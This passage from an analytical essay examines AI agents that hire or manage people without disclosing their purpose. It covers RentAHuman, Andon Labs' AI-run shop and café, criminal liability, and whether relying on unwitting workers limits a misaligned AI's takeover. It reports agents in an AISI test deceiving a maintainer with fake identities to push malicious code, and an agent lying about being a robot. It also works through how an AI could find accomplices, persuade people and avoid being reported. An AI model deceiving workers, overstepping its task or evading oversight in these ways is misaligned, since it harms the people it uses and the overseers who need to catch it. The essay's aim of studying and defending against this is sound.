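Some of the labels seem to have been applied too broadly. One "reconnaissance" post asked for a photograph of a glacier with its location data. The researchers also marked a request to meet a man at a door in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 with a cold soft drink as security-relevant. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026), a paper on criminal law, quotes what is evidently the same post. The post calls the man "My human David", which suggests a stunt more than a plot. The researchers had clearer reason to worry about another post, which asked a worker to find a named person in San Francisco and make contact face to face.

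Seven more of the reconnaissance posts came from one automated system, which had workers telephone an organization and report details such as its opening hours. The calls were probably harmless, but a worker couldn't tell from the request, because tourists, map companies and burglars all want to know when a building is open. By contrast, a $90 job on the same site asked for the design of a robot's shell. The poster made no attempt to hide this, explaining, "I need a body." The post also gave the dimensions, the positions of the screws and the holes for a camera, so nobody could have filled the order without knowing what the object was.

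The abusive posts in the table total 35, or 12% of all posts, but Mehta and Deshkumar elsewhere count 51, or 17%. Older studies that they cite found abuse in about 30% of jobs on Freelancer.com, where people did the hiring. The studies define abuse differently, but these figures provide no evidence that a site built for AI agents attracts more abuse than an ordinary one.

Mehta and Deshkumar also wrote seven simple screening rules, which look for things like shared passwords or requests to move the conversation to a messaging app. The rules flagged 52 posts, only one of them harmless, but the researchers wrote them after labelling these same 303 posts and didn't test them on new ones. Abuse was also common in this sample. On a site where only one post in 1,000 was abusive, the same error rate, one in about 252 harmless posts, would produce about four false alarms for each abusive post. The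 rules also depend on wording, so they catch posts that say "discretion required" but miss abusive posts that just ask for opening hours. Mehta and Deshkumar acknowledge that a careful poster could get round them.

A post from a programmatic channel need not come from an autonomous AI, since a person can use the same channel with a short script. One account posted 20 jobs with a median gap of 28 seconds between them, which suggests software but doesn't show that the software decided what to ask for. Conversely, a bot that operates the ordinary website looks like a person, so the researchers call 32.7% a lower bound. That is fair for automated posting but not for posting by AI agents acting on their own. One account, with the display name "Cursor Agent", posted seven software and design jobs, apparently from inside a programmer's code editor. If the programmer didn't know about these posts,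 the uninformed person was the agent's user, while the workers may have fully understood their jobs.

### How the jobs turned out

Very little of the work on RentAHuman seems to have been finished. The site listed 37 of the 303 posts as completed, but 35 of those showed no worker as hired. The share of places filled was 0.8% according to one table in the study, or about 2.4% based on another of its counts. These figures may miss work done by people who were never hired. One of the researchers applied for a job following an Instagram page, followed it and sent proof, but heard nothing back and was not paid.

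Press accounts from the early weeks are thin but similar. Landes (2026) reports in *Rent-a-Human* that a $40 job collecting a parcel drew 30 applicants but still wasn't done. We Got This Covered relays the story of a worker who took a job delivering flowers to the AI company Anthropic as thanks for creating its model Claude. The worker would be paid only after posting about the delivery on social media, so they decided the job was marketing and dropped it, but the agent kept sending reminders.

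This anecdote is second-hand, but it is a small example of a task specification revealing its purpose. The gesture didn't require publicity, so the requirement to post about it was good evidence that publicity was the real aim. The worker walked away without reporting anyone, though there was little to report.

The site has since grown, at least nominally. Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (2026) put its workforce in the hundreds of thousands in March. Santa Cruz Works' *Rent-a-Human* (2026) cites a WIRED report that the company settles disputes manually and uses paid verification to reduce scams. These measures may help workers get paid, but a verified requester can still withhold a job's purpose.

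### The open-source maintainer

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, noticed unusual traffic leaving one of its tests. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, explains that it had given agents a cybersecurity challenge and run it 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents went beyond the task and acted against real people or organizations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

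In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to an open-source project. It created several fake identities and used them to pressure a maintainer, one of the people who approve changes to the project, to accept the code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions did real harm.

Nobody had told the agent to deceive people, and it apparently did so to try to solve the challenge. The conditions were unusual, though, because AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the challenge look impossible to solve within its limits, but agents misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions too. AISI can't yet tell when the agent was treating the people it contacted as real and when it was treating them as part of an exercise.

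This agent hid more than GPT-4 did in 2023, since the maintainer didn't know who was asking or what the code was for. But the maintainer had to read the code to review it, and so could check what it did, whatever the fake identities said to vouch for it. A lorry driver who believes he is carrying cabins has no reason to open the roof, but a maintainer's job is to look for this sort of problem, which made the maintainer an especially poor choice of unwitting helper. This is only one refusal, though, and AISI warns that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being alert.

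### AI systems as employers

Most public information about AI systems supervising staff comes from Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that sets agents up as managers and publishes what goes wrong. *Towards a happy future with AI employers*, the company's account, describes an early trial in its own office, in which an agent had to get a gym assembled. The agent found a worker online, gave him instructions by telephone, watched his progress through a camera and paid him, without disclosing that it was an AI. The worker could presumably see from the parts that he was building a gym, and he had someone to ask if he got stuck, so the job was very different from an order for steel tubes with no stated purpose.

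In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a San Francisco shop run by an AI agent called Luna. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, the company signed a three-year lease, gave the agent $100,000 and told it to make a profit. Luna hired two people, and SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Luna didn't tell them at their interviews that their boss would be an AI. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Andon Market opens in San Francisco* adds that Luna admitted this only when pressed, for example when candidates asked it to turn its camera on. The applicants knew they were applying to work in a shop but, as with GPT-4, were missing information about who was asking.

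The later problems were mostly ordinary bad management. Luna didn't schedule anyone for the opening day and had to find an employee at the last minute. Another problem was an employee who performed so poorly that co-founder Lukas Petersson thought a human boss would probably have fired them much sooner. Luna issued warnings and arranged training for months, and recommended dismissal only after somebody reminded it of its own rules. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

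The company's café in Stockholm, which opened in mid-April under an agent called Mona, provides better evidence about catching errors. Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of the first week of ordering, in which Mona bought 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook them, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also ordered 22.5 kg of tinned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put the strangest purchases on a shelf where customers could see them.

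The baristas could see these mistakes because they knew what the food was for. Someone hired only to take in deliveries, without knowing they were for a café, could have checked that 120 eggs had arrived unbroken and would have had no reason to object. But the baristas' knowledge didn't help much until after an order had gone in, because the agent ordered without asking them. PC Gamer's *Google AI bot put in charge of Swedish coffee shop* reports that Mona sometimes ordered far too much bread and sometimes none, and on the days it ordered none, the café had no sandwiches. To prevent this, the baristas would also have needed to see the orders before Mona placed them.

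The café hasn't been a commercial success. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reported in May that the café had taken in a little over $5,700 and had less than $5,000 left of its original budget. This is weak evidence about unwitting workers, because coffee is a competitive trade and the café's staff knew what they were doing.

Neither these trials nor the RentAHuman study measured the quality of the work people do for an AI that hides its purpose. The trials produced real results, good and bad, but their purpose was open. RentAHuman has posts whose purpose workers couldn't know, but almost no finished work, and the study didn't assess its quality. Andon Labs also reports on itself and gets publicity from funny failures, so it may have reported incidents like the eggs and left out weeks in which everything arrived on time. The shop's workers are formally employees of Andon Labs with guaranteed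 pay (Fortune, 2026), so they can argue with the agent without risking their wages, unlike a stranger doing a $25 job.

### Who is responsible

A worker who unknowingly helps with a crime usually isn't guilty of it. Krook applies the English legal principle of innocent agency to people hired by AI agents. An innocent agent is someone who doesn't know that another person is using them to commit a crime. The law treats the person who planned the crime as the one who committed it. In the old case of *Saunders and Archer*, a man gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she gave part of it to their child, who died. The wife didn't know about the poison, and the court convicted only the husband of the murder.

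The principle may not protect someone who avoids finding out. A person is guilty of helping with a crime only if they know at least the essential facts that make it one, but deliberately not asking may count as knowing. Suppose an AI agent hires one person to rent a van and another to drive it to an address near a bank. If neither knows about or suspects a robbery, both are innocent agents. A driver who suspects one and chooses not to ask is in a much weaker position, rather like the money mules who ignore their bank's warnings.

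When a human plans a robbery that unwitting people carry out, the planner is guilty. When an AI agent plans it, there may be nobody to hold guilty. Krook imagines a user who tells an agent to "make me lots of money" and finds weeks later that it has hired people and set up an illegal pyramid scheme. Neither the user nor the developer intended a crime, and the agent isn't a legal person and can't have a guilty mind. If the hired people didn't know about the scheme either, no one has committed an offence, even though somebody has lost their savings.

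Krook goes through five such scenarios, with four parties in each, and finds clear liability in only one of the 20 outcomes, that of a user who sets out to commit a crime. Ten outcomes depend on what the party knew, intended or neglected, and in the other nine the party isn't liable. This count overstates the gap in liability, because five of those nine are the AI agent itself, which the law doesn't hold responsible for anything. It also gives each scenario equal weight, although a user with criminal intent is presumably far more common at present than an agent that invents a pyramid scheme. There is nobody to convict only when the workers know nothing and the user either meant no harm or can't be found.

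If the user can't be found, the workers may be the only people the police can identify. Krook thinks this would give the authorities a strong incentive to hold them responsible. Something similar happened in the Kim Jong-nam case, where the two women were the only suspects within reach.

To narrow the gap, Krook would make developers liable as companies for poor safety systems, without proof that a particular employee intended harm. He also proposes strict liability, which requires no proof of a guilty mind, for users and workers who take risks that are common knowledge. The proposal doesn't make clear how this would work for workers. Depending on what a court considers common knowledge, it might make people liable for accepting a large, unexplained transfer of money from an agent, but it could also make liable the kind of person the innocent agent principle exists to protect.

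He expects that case law might create a milder duty, requiring workers to take reasonable care that an agent isn't giving them illegal orders. Such a duty would change the incentive to ask questions. At present, a worker with no suspicions is legally safer not asking what a job is for, because a worker who gets an honest answer and goes ahead can no longer plead ignorance.

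## Does reliance on unwitting people limit a misaligned AI?

AI agents have so far given people only small jobs. People who worry about a misaligned AI taking power imagine much larger projects, and in some of their scenarios someone does an essential job without knowing who wants it done or why.

The best-known example of an AI relying on unwitting people comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, which argues that a sufficiently capable AI would kill everyone if its developers hadn't first learned to control its goals. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. In the essay's scenario, the AI needs a person for one physical step, so it bribes or persuades someone "who has no idea they're dealing with an AGI". Yudkowsky doesn't mention what this person thinks the work is for, and he assumes they do it properly.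 He offers the scenario as a lower bound on what a very capable AI could do, so he can assume that its instructions are good. That assumption is less safe for the first AI able to attempt such a plan, which might be only barely capable of it.

In a short story about an AI that gets out of control, a company builds highly automated factories that its AI designed. The few people still working on the construction know little about what the factories are for, and the managers don't know much more. The finance chief admits that the AI writes her emails, and that she sometimes sends them without knowing who the recipient is or why the message is necessary. She is also an unwitting worker, although she thinks of the AI as her assistant.

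More analytical accounts give unwitting people a smaller part. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, lists eleven factors that could help or hinder an AI seeking power, including human labour and secrecy. Secrecy matters because gaining power is harder once people notice and try to stop it. He includes the list partly to show that an AI seeking power could still be a long way from getting it. Christiano (2023), in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, describes a scenario that barely needs unwitting workers, because AI systems already run the factories, warehouses and data centres before anything goes wrong.

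### The limiting argument

The experience of human principals suggests that finding people to do the work isn't enough. That gives an argument that reliance on unwitting people would hold a misaligned AI back:

1. The AI needs people for some steps of its project.
2. Most of those people would refuse if they knew the purpose.
3. Hiding the purpose makes their work worse and leaves them less able to catch errors.
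4. The project can't absorb the loss.

These conditions don't have to hold for every job in the project. If 29 of 30 steps are routine and the other is delicate work that nobody would knowingly do, that one step is enough to stop the project, provided the AI can't do without it. But the AI can get around the problem differently at each step, such as by using a robot for one and a bribe for another.

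### Machines in place of people

A misaligned AI may not need people at all. Carlsmith points out that it could control automated factories, vehicles and laboratories much more easily than ones that need human labour, and that there may be many more automated ones by the time such an AI exists.

A machine also can't report the principal. The buyer of the heat-exchanger tubes could send a computer-controlled workshop every instruction about burrs, cutting oil and pressure tests, and only a person who read the file could learn anything from it. But the machines would make a 52 mm tube if the file gave that size by mistake instead of 25 mm, and they wouldn't detect a ridge unless someone had programmed them to look for it, so the AI would have to supply all the judgement itself.

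The worker could also be another AI. If it doesn't share the principal's goals, it poses much the same problem as a person. It may refuse a request it recognises as harmful, and if it doesn't recognise the harm, it will fill gaps in the instructions to suit the wrong purpose. Christiano expects that in a world full of AI systems, others would usually oppose one that behaved badly or report it to people. But he worries that systems trained in similar ways may have the same flaw. Each might behave well while a takeover was impossible, then join in once the others seemed likely to, which he compares to a coup. In that case, a misaligned AI would have many witting workers.

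Physical work still needs people at some point. Even a largely automated factory needs someone to repair the machines, and AI agents post jobs on RentAHuman because they can't collect a parcel themselves. The first premise is therefore plausible today, but it will weaken as automation spreads, so any protection it gives is temporary.

### Accomplices and partial truths

An AI doesn't have to hide anything from someone who is willing to help. Carlsmith's list of ways to control human labour includes paying people, some of whom are willing to do illegal work, and using promises, persuasion, threats and blackmail. A witting accomplice can catch errors as well as anyone. Human principals have found such people. FIN7's systems administrator, for example, stayed on after realising what the company was.

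But the AI has to find its accomplices, and asking reveals the secret to everyone who refuses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one person in 100 would agree, and that one in 20 of those who refuse reports the approach. Each request then has a 1% chance of success and a 0.99 × 0.05 = 4.95% chance of a report. The probability that the AI finds an accomplice before anyone reports it is 1 / (1 + 4.95), or about 17%. If one person in five would agree, the probability is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.04), or about 83%. The AI's chance of success therefore depends heavily on how well it can judge who is sympathetic.

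There is some evidence that AI can get sympathetic people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models discuss a real petition by text with British adults for about seven minutes. In the second experiment, these people were 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign the petition, with their name and email address, than people who chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The effect was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. The study found no sign that the models and persuasion strategies that changed opinions most also produced the most signatures. Signing a petition is legal and takes about a minute, so this is weak evidence about whether AI could persuade people to commit a crime.

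Krook also recounts the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a chatbot companion in 2021 that he meant to kill the Queen. The chatbot called this "very wise" and told him he could do it. Police later arrested him carrying a crossbow in the grounds of a royal residence. The judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason he went ahead. But the idea was Chail's own and he wasn't carrying out a plan of the chatbot's, so the case shows only that talking to an AI can strengthen an existing intention.

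A misaligned AI could also tell people part of the truth. If it needs a data centre, it can tell the electricians, the planners and the bank that it is building one. They would work as well for it as for any other customer, because what the computers will eventually run doesn't affect the wiring. Most people don't expect to be told more than that. Christiano says he has little idea what goes on inside an Amazon warehouse and trusts that somebody has arranged it sensibly. Carlsmith notes that an AI's main route to power could be peaceful, for example by selling goods and services that people want.

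This objection is serious because it removes the tradeoff from much of any project. Workers know the part of the purpose that matters for their job, and the hidden part affects only whether they would take the job. But hiding the larger purpose doesn't help with jobs that are alarming in themselves. A technician will hesitate to disable a safety alarm even without knowing anything about the larger plan. Reliance on unwitting people therefore limits an AI mainly at steps that would look wrong in isolation, or that only make sense to someone who knows the whole plan. Nobody knows how many such steps a takeover would need, and an AI that could gain power through ordinary business might not need any.

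### Instructions, answers and persuasion

A human principal gets tired of writing instructions and answering calls, but an AI could write 200 pages for every job, answer the foreman within seconds at any hour, and watch the work through a camera. The Malaysian centrifuge factory needed a witting supervisor, who became a CIA source, whereas an AI could supervise each worker with a copy of itself. Carlsmith thinks copies of one system might share information and coordinate much more effectively than a group of people. The foreman could also put the question about the ridge directly to the AI, with no intermediaries to lose it.

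These advantages would probably make an AI a better covert principal than most humans in fields it understands well. But in a field where it is weak, it can't write instructions that replace the worker's judgement. An author who doesn't know that the saw leaves burrs, or that burrs obstruct the flow, can leave them out of even 200 pages of instructions. The AI can't check the work either, because it could see the ridge without recognizing it as a defect. Its quick answers don't help if the foreman has no reason to ask. When the agent running the Stockholm café ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, staff who knew what the eggs were for had to point out the problem.

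Carlsmith is concerned with systems that beat the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as strategy or persuasion, but he notes that they may not do so at all such tasks. Where such a system is weaker than the people it hires, it needs their judgement most, so hiding the purpose does the most damage. It could hire an expert to write the specification or inspect the results, but an expert who can do that will often be able to work out what the work is for. An AI that is better than the experts in every field it needs, like the one in Yudkowsky's scenario, would lose much less by hiding the purpose.

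A longer specification also reveals more about the purpose of the work, and workers no longer need expertise to interpret it. They can show a drawing to a chatbot and ask what it might be for. The chatbot may be wrong, and some will refuse to answer, but workers' ability to ask makes it harder for a principal to count on their ignorance.

An AI might also persuade a doubtful worker to help. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person who was trying to persuade them, and then rated it again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved opinion, compared with a chat on a neutral topic.

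| Persuader | Average change in opinion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same kind of debaters after eight hours of coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | about 14 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from the speed and length of its messages. They averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI systems to the debaters' speed and message length, the systems did no better than the coached debaters. An AI instructing a machinist by telephone might therefore lose much of its advantage, although the study didn't test speech.

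Participants were also bad at spotting falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated with whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up (r = 0.05). So a worker who asks an AI about an odd instruction and gets a long, confident, false answer will probably not notice that it is false.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. An AI increased donations by 21 pence per person over a control group, compared with about 7 pence for professional canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity.

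Five to ten months after the first three experiments, the AI's effect on participants' opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months. A worker who has to keep quiet for a year may therefore start to doubt what the AI told them. But an AI employer could talk to its workers every day, and nobody has tested whether repeated conversations sustain the effect. The participants were paid volunteers with at most £1 at stake, so we don't know how well an AI could persuade someone who risks prison.

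Even great persuasive skill would do little to improve the quality of the work an AI gets. It could persuade the foreman to take the order, work harder on it and ignore his doubts, but he still wouldn't know that the ridge matters. Persuading him that everything is in order might even stop him from mentioning the 52 mm on the drawing.

### Trying again, or going slowly

An AI with enough money could respond to bad work by repeating whole projects, much as a buyer who can't prevent bad tubes can order extra and scrap them. It may also have time to try again. Carlsmith suggests that a misaligned AI with long-term goals might behave well long after its release, because seeking power openly wouldn't yet be worth the risk of detection. In the meantime, it could do useful, ordinary-looking work that gives nobody a reason to look closer.

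An AI that is weak in the field often can't tell whether an attempt has worked, and each failure gives somebody a chance to notice. Suppose, for illustration, that one attempt in five succeeds, and that people discover one in ten of the failures and shut the project down. The AI then has a 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.08), or about 71%, chance of succeeding before it is discovered. If people discover half the failures, the chance falls to 33%. So it matters whether failed attempts leave traces. A failed theft or an injured worker is more likely to bring in the police than a bad batch of tubes, which can be scrapped.

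The chances also change between attempts, because people learn from failures. Carlsmith thinks a serious incident could lead to product recalls, new laws and international agreements. This would make the second attempt harder than the first, which the calculation above ignores. Yudkowsky argues that people get only one try at controlling a dangerous AI. An AI that people can still switch off, or replace with a newer model, may not get many tries either.

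But failures can teach the AI too. Carlsmith points out that if developers punish a system for lies they catch, it may learn to avoid only the lies they would catch. Christiano describes a similar risk with larger misbehaviour. A system that people have corrected for small, visible offences might learn to behave, or it might learn that half measures don't work. If it learns the second lesson, a quiet period after an early failure wouldn't show that the danger had passed.

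The longer a covert principal's project lasts, the more its workers learn, and the more of them will see something that doesn't fit the cover story. An AI that spends years on legitimate business avoids this problem, but most of what it does isn't covert delegation. The fourth premise is probably strongest when the AI is in a hurry, perhaps because a competitor is about to overtake it or its developers plan to retrain it.

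### The chance that somebody reports

Besides doing bad work, a worker may become suspicious and tell somebody. Even if each worker is very unlikely to do this, the chance that at least one does grows with the number of workers. If each of 100 workers independently has a 1% chance of reporting the project, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

| Number of workers | Chance of a report if each reports with probability 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
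|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 40% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The table suggests that a project with a thousand unwitting workers can't stay hidden for long, while one that needs only a few is unlikely to be discovered. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI needs one person. But nobody has measured how often unwitting workers report, and the calculation assumes that workers act independently.

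It makes little difference that most workers will have nothing to be suspicious of. If 95 of the 100 workers saw only ordinary requests and never reported anything, and the other five each had a 20% chance of doing so, the average chance of reporting would still be 1%. The chance of at least one report would be about 67%, slightly higher than before.

The chance that at least one worker reports can be much lower if the workers' suspicions depend on the same thing, such as a shared cover story. Suppose 100 workers hear the same story, and there is a 90% chance that it holds and nobody suspects anything. If it breaks down, each worker has a 10% chance of reporting. Each worker's overall chance of reporting is then 1%, but the chance of at least one report is only 10%, compared with 63% if each worker had an independent 1% chance. If the story does break down, though, about ten reports arrive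 at once, and they are harder to dismiss than a single report.

Workers may also leave reporting to one another. The table shows the same 63% chance of at least one report for 100 workers who each report with a probability of 1% and for 1,000 workers who each report with a probability of 0.1%. So if people in the larger group are a tenth as likely to report because they expect somebody else to, the extra 900 workers don't make a report more likely.

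Somebody then has to act on the report. If each report has a one in ten chance of stopping the project, independently of the others, the chance that the 100 workers stop it is about 10%. Walter Somers reported its Iraqi order within weeks, but the work continued for almost two years. Reports can also go to the wrong place. The driver who found drones in his load on the way to a Russian air base called his employer, who was running the operation. Someone working for an AI would most naturally raise doubts with the AI.

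A report may also come too late. If workers report at a steady rate and only reports from the first half of the project are in time to matter, the 63% falls to about 39%.

An official who receives a good report may still not know what to do with it. Christiano writes in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a reply to Yudkowsky, that even if everybody agreed that powerful AI was risky, there is a good chance that the world would respond in a "totally unproductive way". He is writing about the danger as a whole, whereas somebody could stop a single reported project without any wider agreement. But a police officer who hears that a company's anonymous manager may be an AI with bad intentions would need to take the idea seriously before acting on it.

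Finally, the official who reads the report may also be an AI. Christiano expects AI systems to eventually do most of the monitoring of other AI systems, and even ordinary law enforcement. A hundred people's independent reports could then all go to a single system, or to several systems with the same flaw. If one report isn't passed on, the others may not be either.

### Stating the purpose

One way to make covert delegation harder is to make it normal for buyers to state a purpose when they request work, parts, materials or access that could be used to do serious harm. A buyer's silence is weak evidence of harm now because so many honest buyers don't explain their orders. Suppose that one order in 1,000 is harmful and nine in ten harmful buyers don't state a purpose. If half of honest buyers don't either, an unexplained order has about a 0.2% chance of being harmful. If only one honest buyer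 in 50 doesn't state a purpose, the chance is about 4%.

Harmful buyers would then lie about what their order is for. But the workshop can compare the stated purpose with the drawing, as British firms did when Iraq's specifications didn't match the piping it said it wanted. The lie also leads workers to fill gaps in the instructions to suit the stated use instead of the real one.

The measure would burden honest companies, which have secrets too. A manufacturer with an unannounced product would have to trust its suppliers or pay for confidentiality agreements. That is a reason to limit the rule to work where an unnoticed harmful purpose would do great damage. The rule would also do little about the data centre, whose stated purpose is true.

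### Disclosing that the employer is an AI

Workers on RentAHuman cannot tell whether their employer is a person or a program, as Mehta and Deshkumar point out. If they knew it was a program, they would at least have a reason to ask which person is responsible for the job. But disclosure might not make them much harder to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not reduce their effect on people.

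The law on telling workers that they are dealing with an AI is patchy. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which applies from August 2026, requires companies that supply AI systems meant to interact directly with people to design them so that those people are told they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. That should cover an agent built to hire and instruct workers. The Act also requires employers to tell staff before using a high-risk AI system at their workplace, but this rule doesn't apply yet, and someone who posts a $25 job online probably doesn't count as an employer.

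A narrower California rule, in force since 2019, bans using a bot online to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or sale, or to influence their vote. Hiring a person might count as buying a service from them, but the rule covers only intentional deception of this kind.

These rules cover who is asking and don't require anyone to state what the work is for. They also apply to people and companies. A developer can build disclosure into its system, but a misaligned AI may evade it, and a fine won't deter the AI. GPT-4, for example, lied when the TaskRabbit worker asked if it was a robot. Disclosure is more reliable when the AI doesn't control it, such as when a platform checks who owns an account before showing a job to workers.

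### Checking customers and limiting agents

Identity checks make it harder for an AI to hide behind a shell company or impersonate a person, two methods that Carlsmith mentions. They are less useful if a real person lends the AI their name, knowingly or not. Checking each customer also misses a project split between suppliers. The British government, for example, had two firms' orders for the Iraqi supergun and didn't connect them. A platform that sees every job an account has posted can more easily notice that three harmless requests belong together, but it has to keep records that many honest customers would rather it didn't keep.

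Developers can limit what an agent does with its own software, for example by blocking certain websites. But according to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, an agent that can hire people can get past those limits by paying for physical presence, access that depends on someone's identity, or social influence. The review lists the worker's consent, screening for prohibited tasks and authority to spend money among the things such hiring involves. Spending authority may be the easiest of these to control, because an agent that needs a person's approval for each payment can't secretly hire many workers.

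But approval works only if the person pays attention. The review describes Magentic-UI, a research system that asks users to approve risky actions, and notes that the system's tests don't show whether this supervision stays effective over long periods or many tasks. Someone who approves 300 payments a day may end up like the finance chief in the story, who sent emails without knowing why they were necessary.

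### Making reports easier and more useful

In the earlier example, a worker who had a one in ten chance of changing anything by reporting an order would stay silent until the chance of harm passed 20%. If half of all reports changed something, that threshold would fall to 4%. A reporting channel that tells people what happened to their reports might therefore get more reports, and get them earlier, as long as reports do lead to changes.

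Gig workers have particular reasons to stay silent. Mehta and Deshkumar found that a requester on RentAHuman can close a job without ever formally assigning it to the worker, who may be left without pay or recourse after doing something legally risky. They add that some workers may be unknowing accessories to fraud. Workers in these positions who go to the police have to admit their own part. Legal protection for people who come forward promptly, and pay for jobs they stop on reasonable suspicion, would reduce this risk.

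Any channel that makes reporting easy will also attract mistaken reports about harmless customers, probably far more than correct ones. Staff who mostly see false alarms may start to ignore reports, so the channel needs people with the time and knowledge to investigate. It should also be separate from the employer, and at least some of the people who read the reports should not depend on the AI system that hired the workers.
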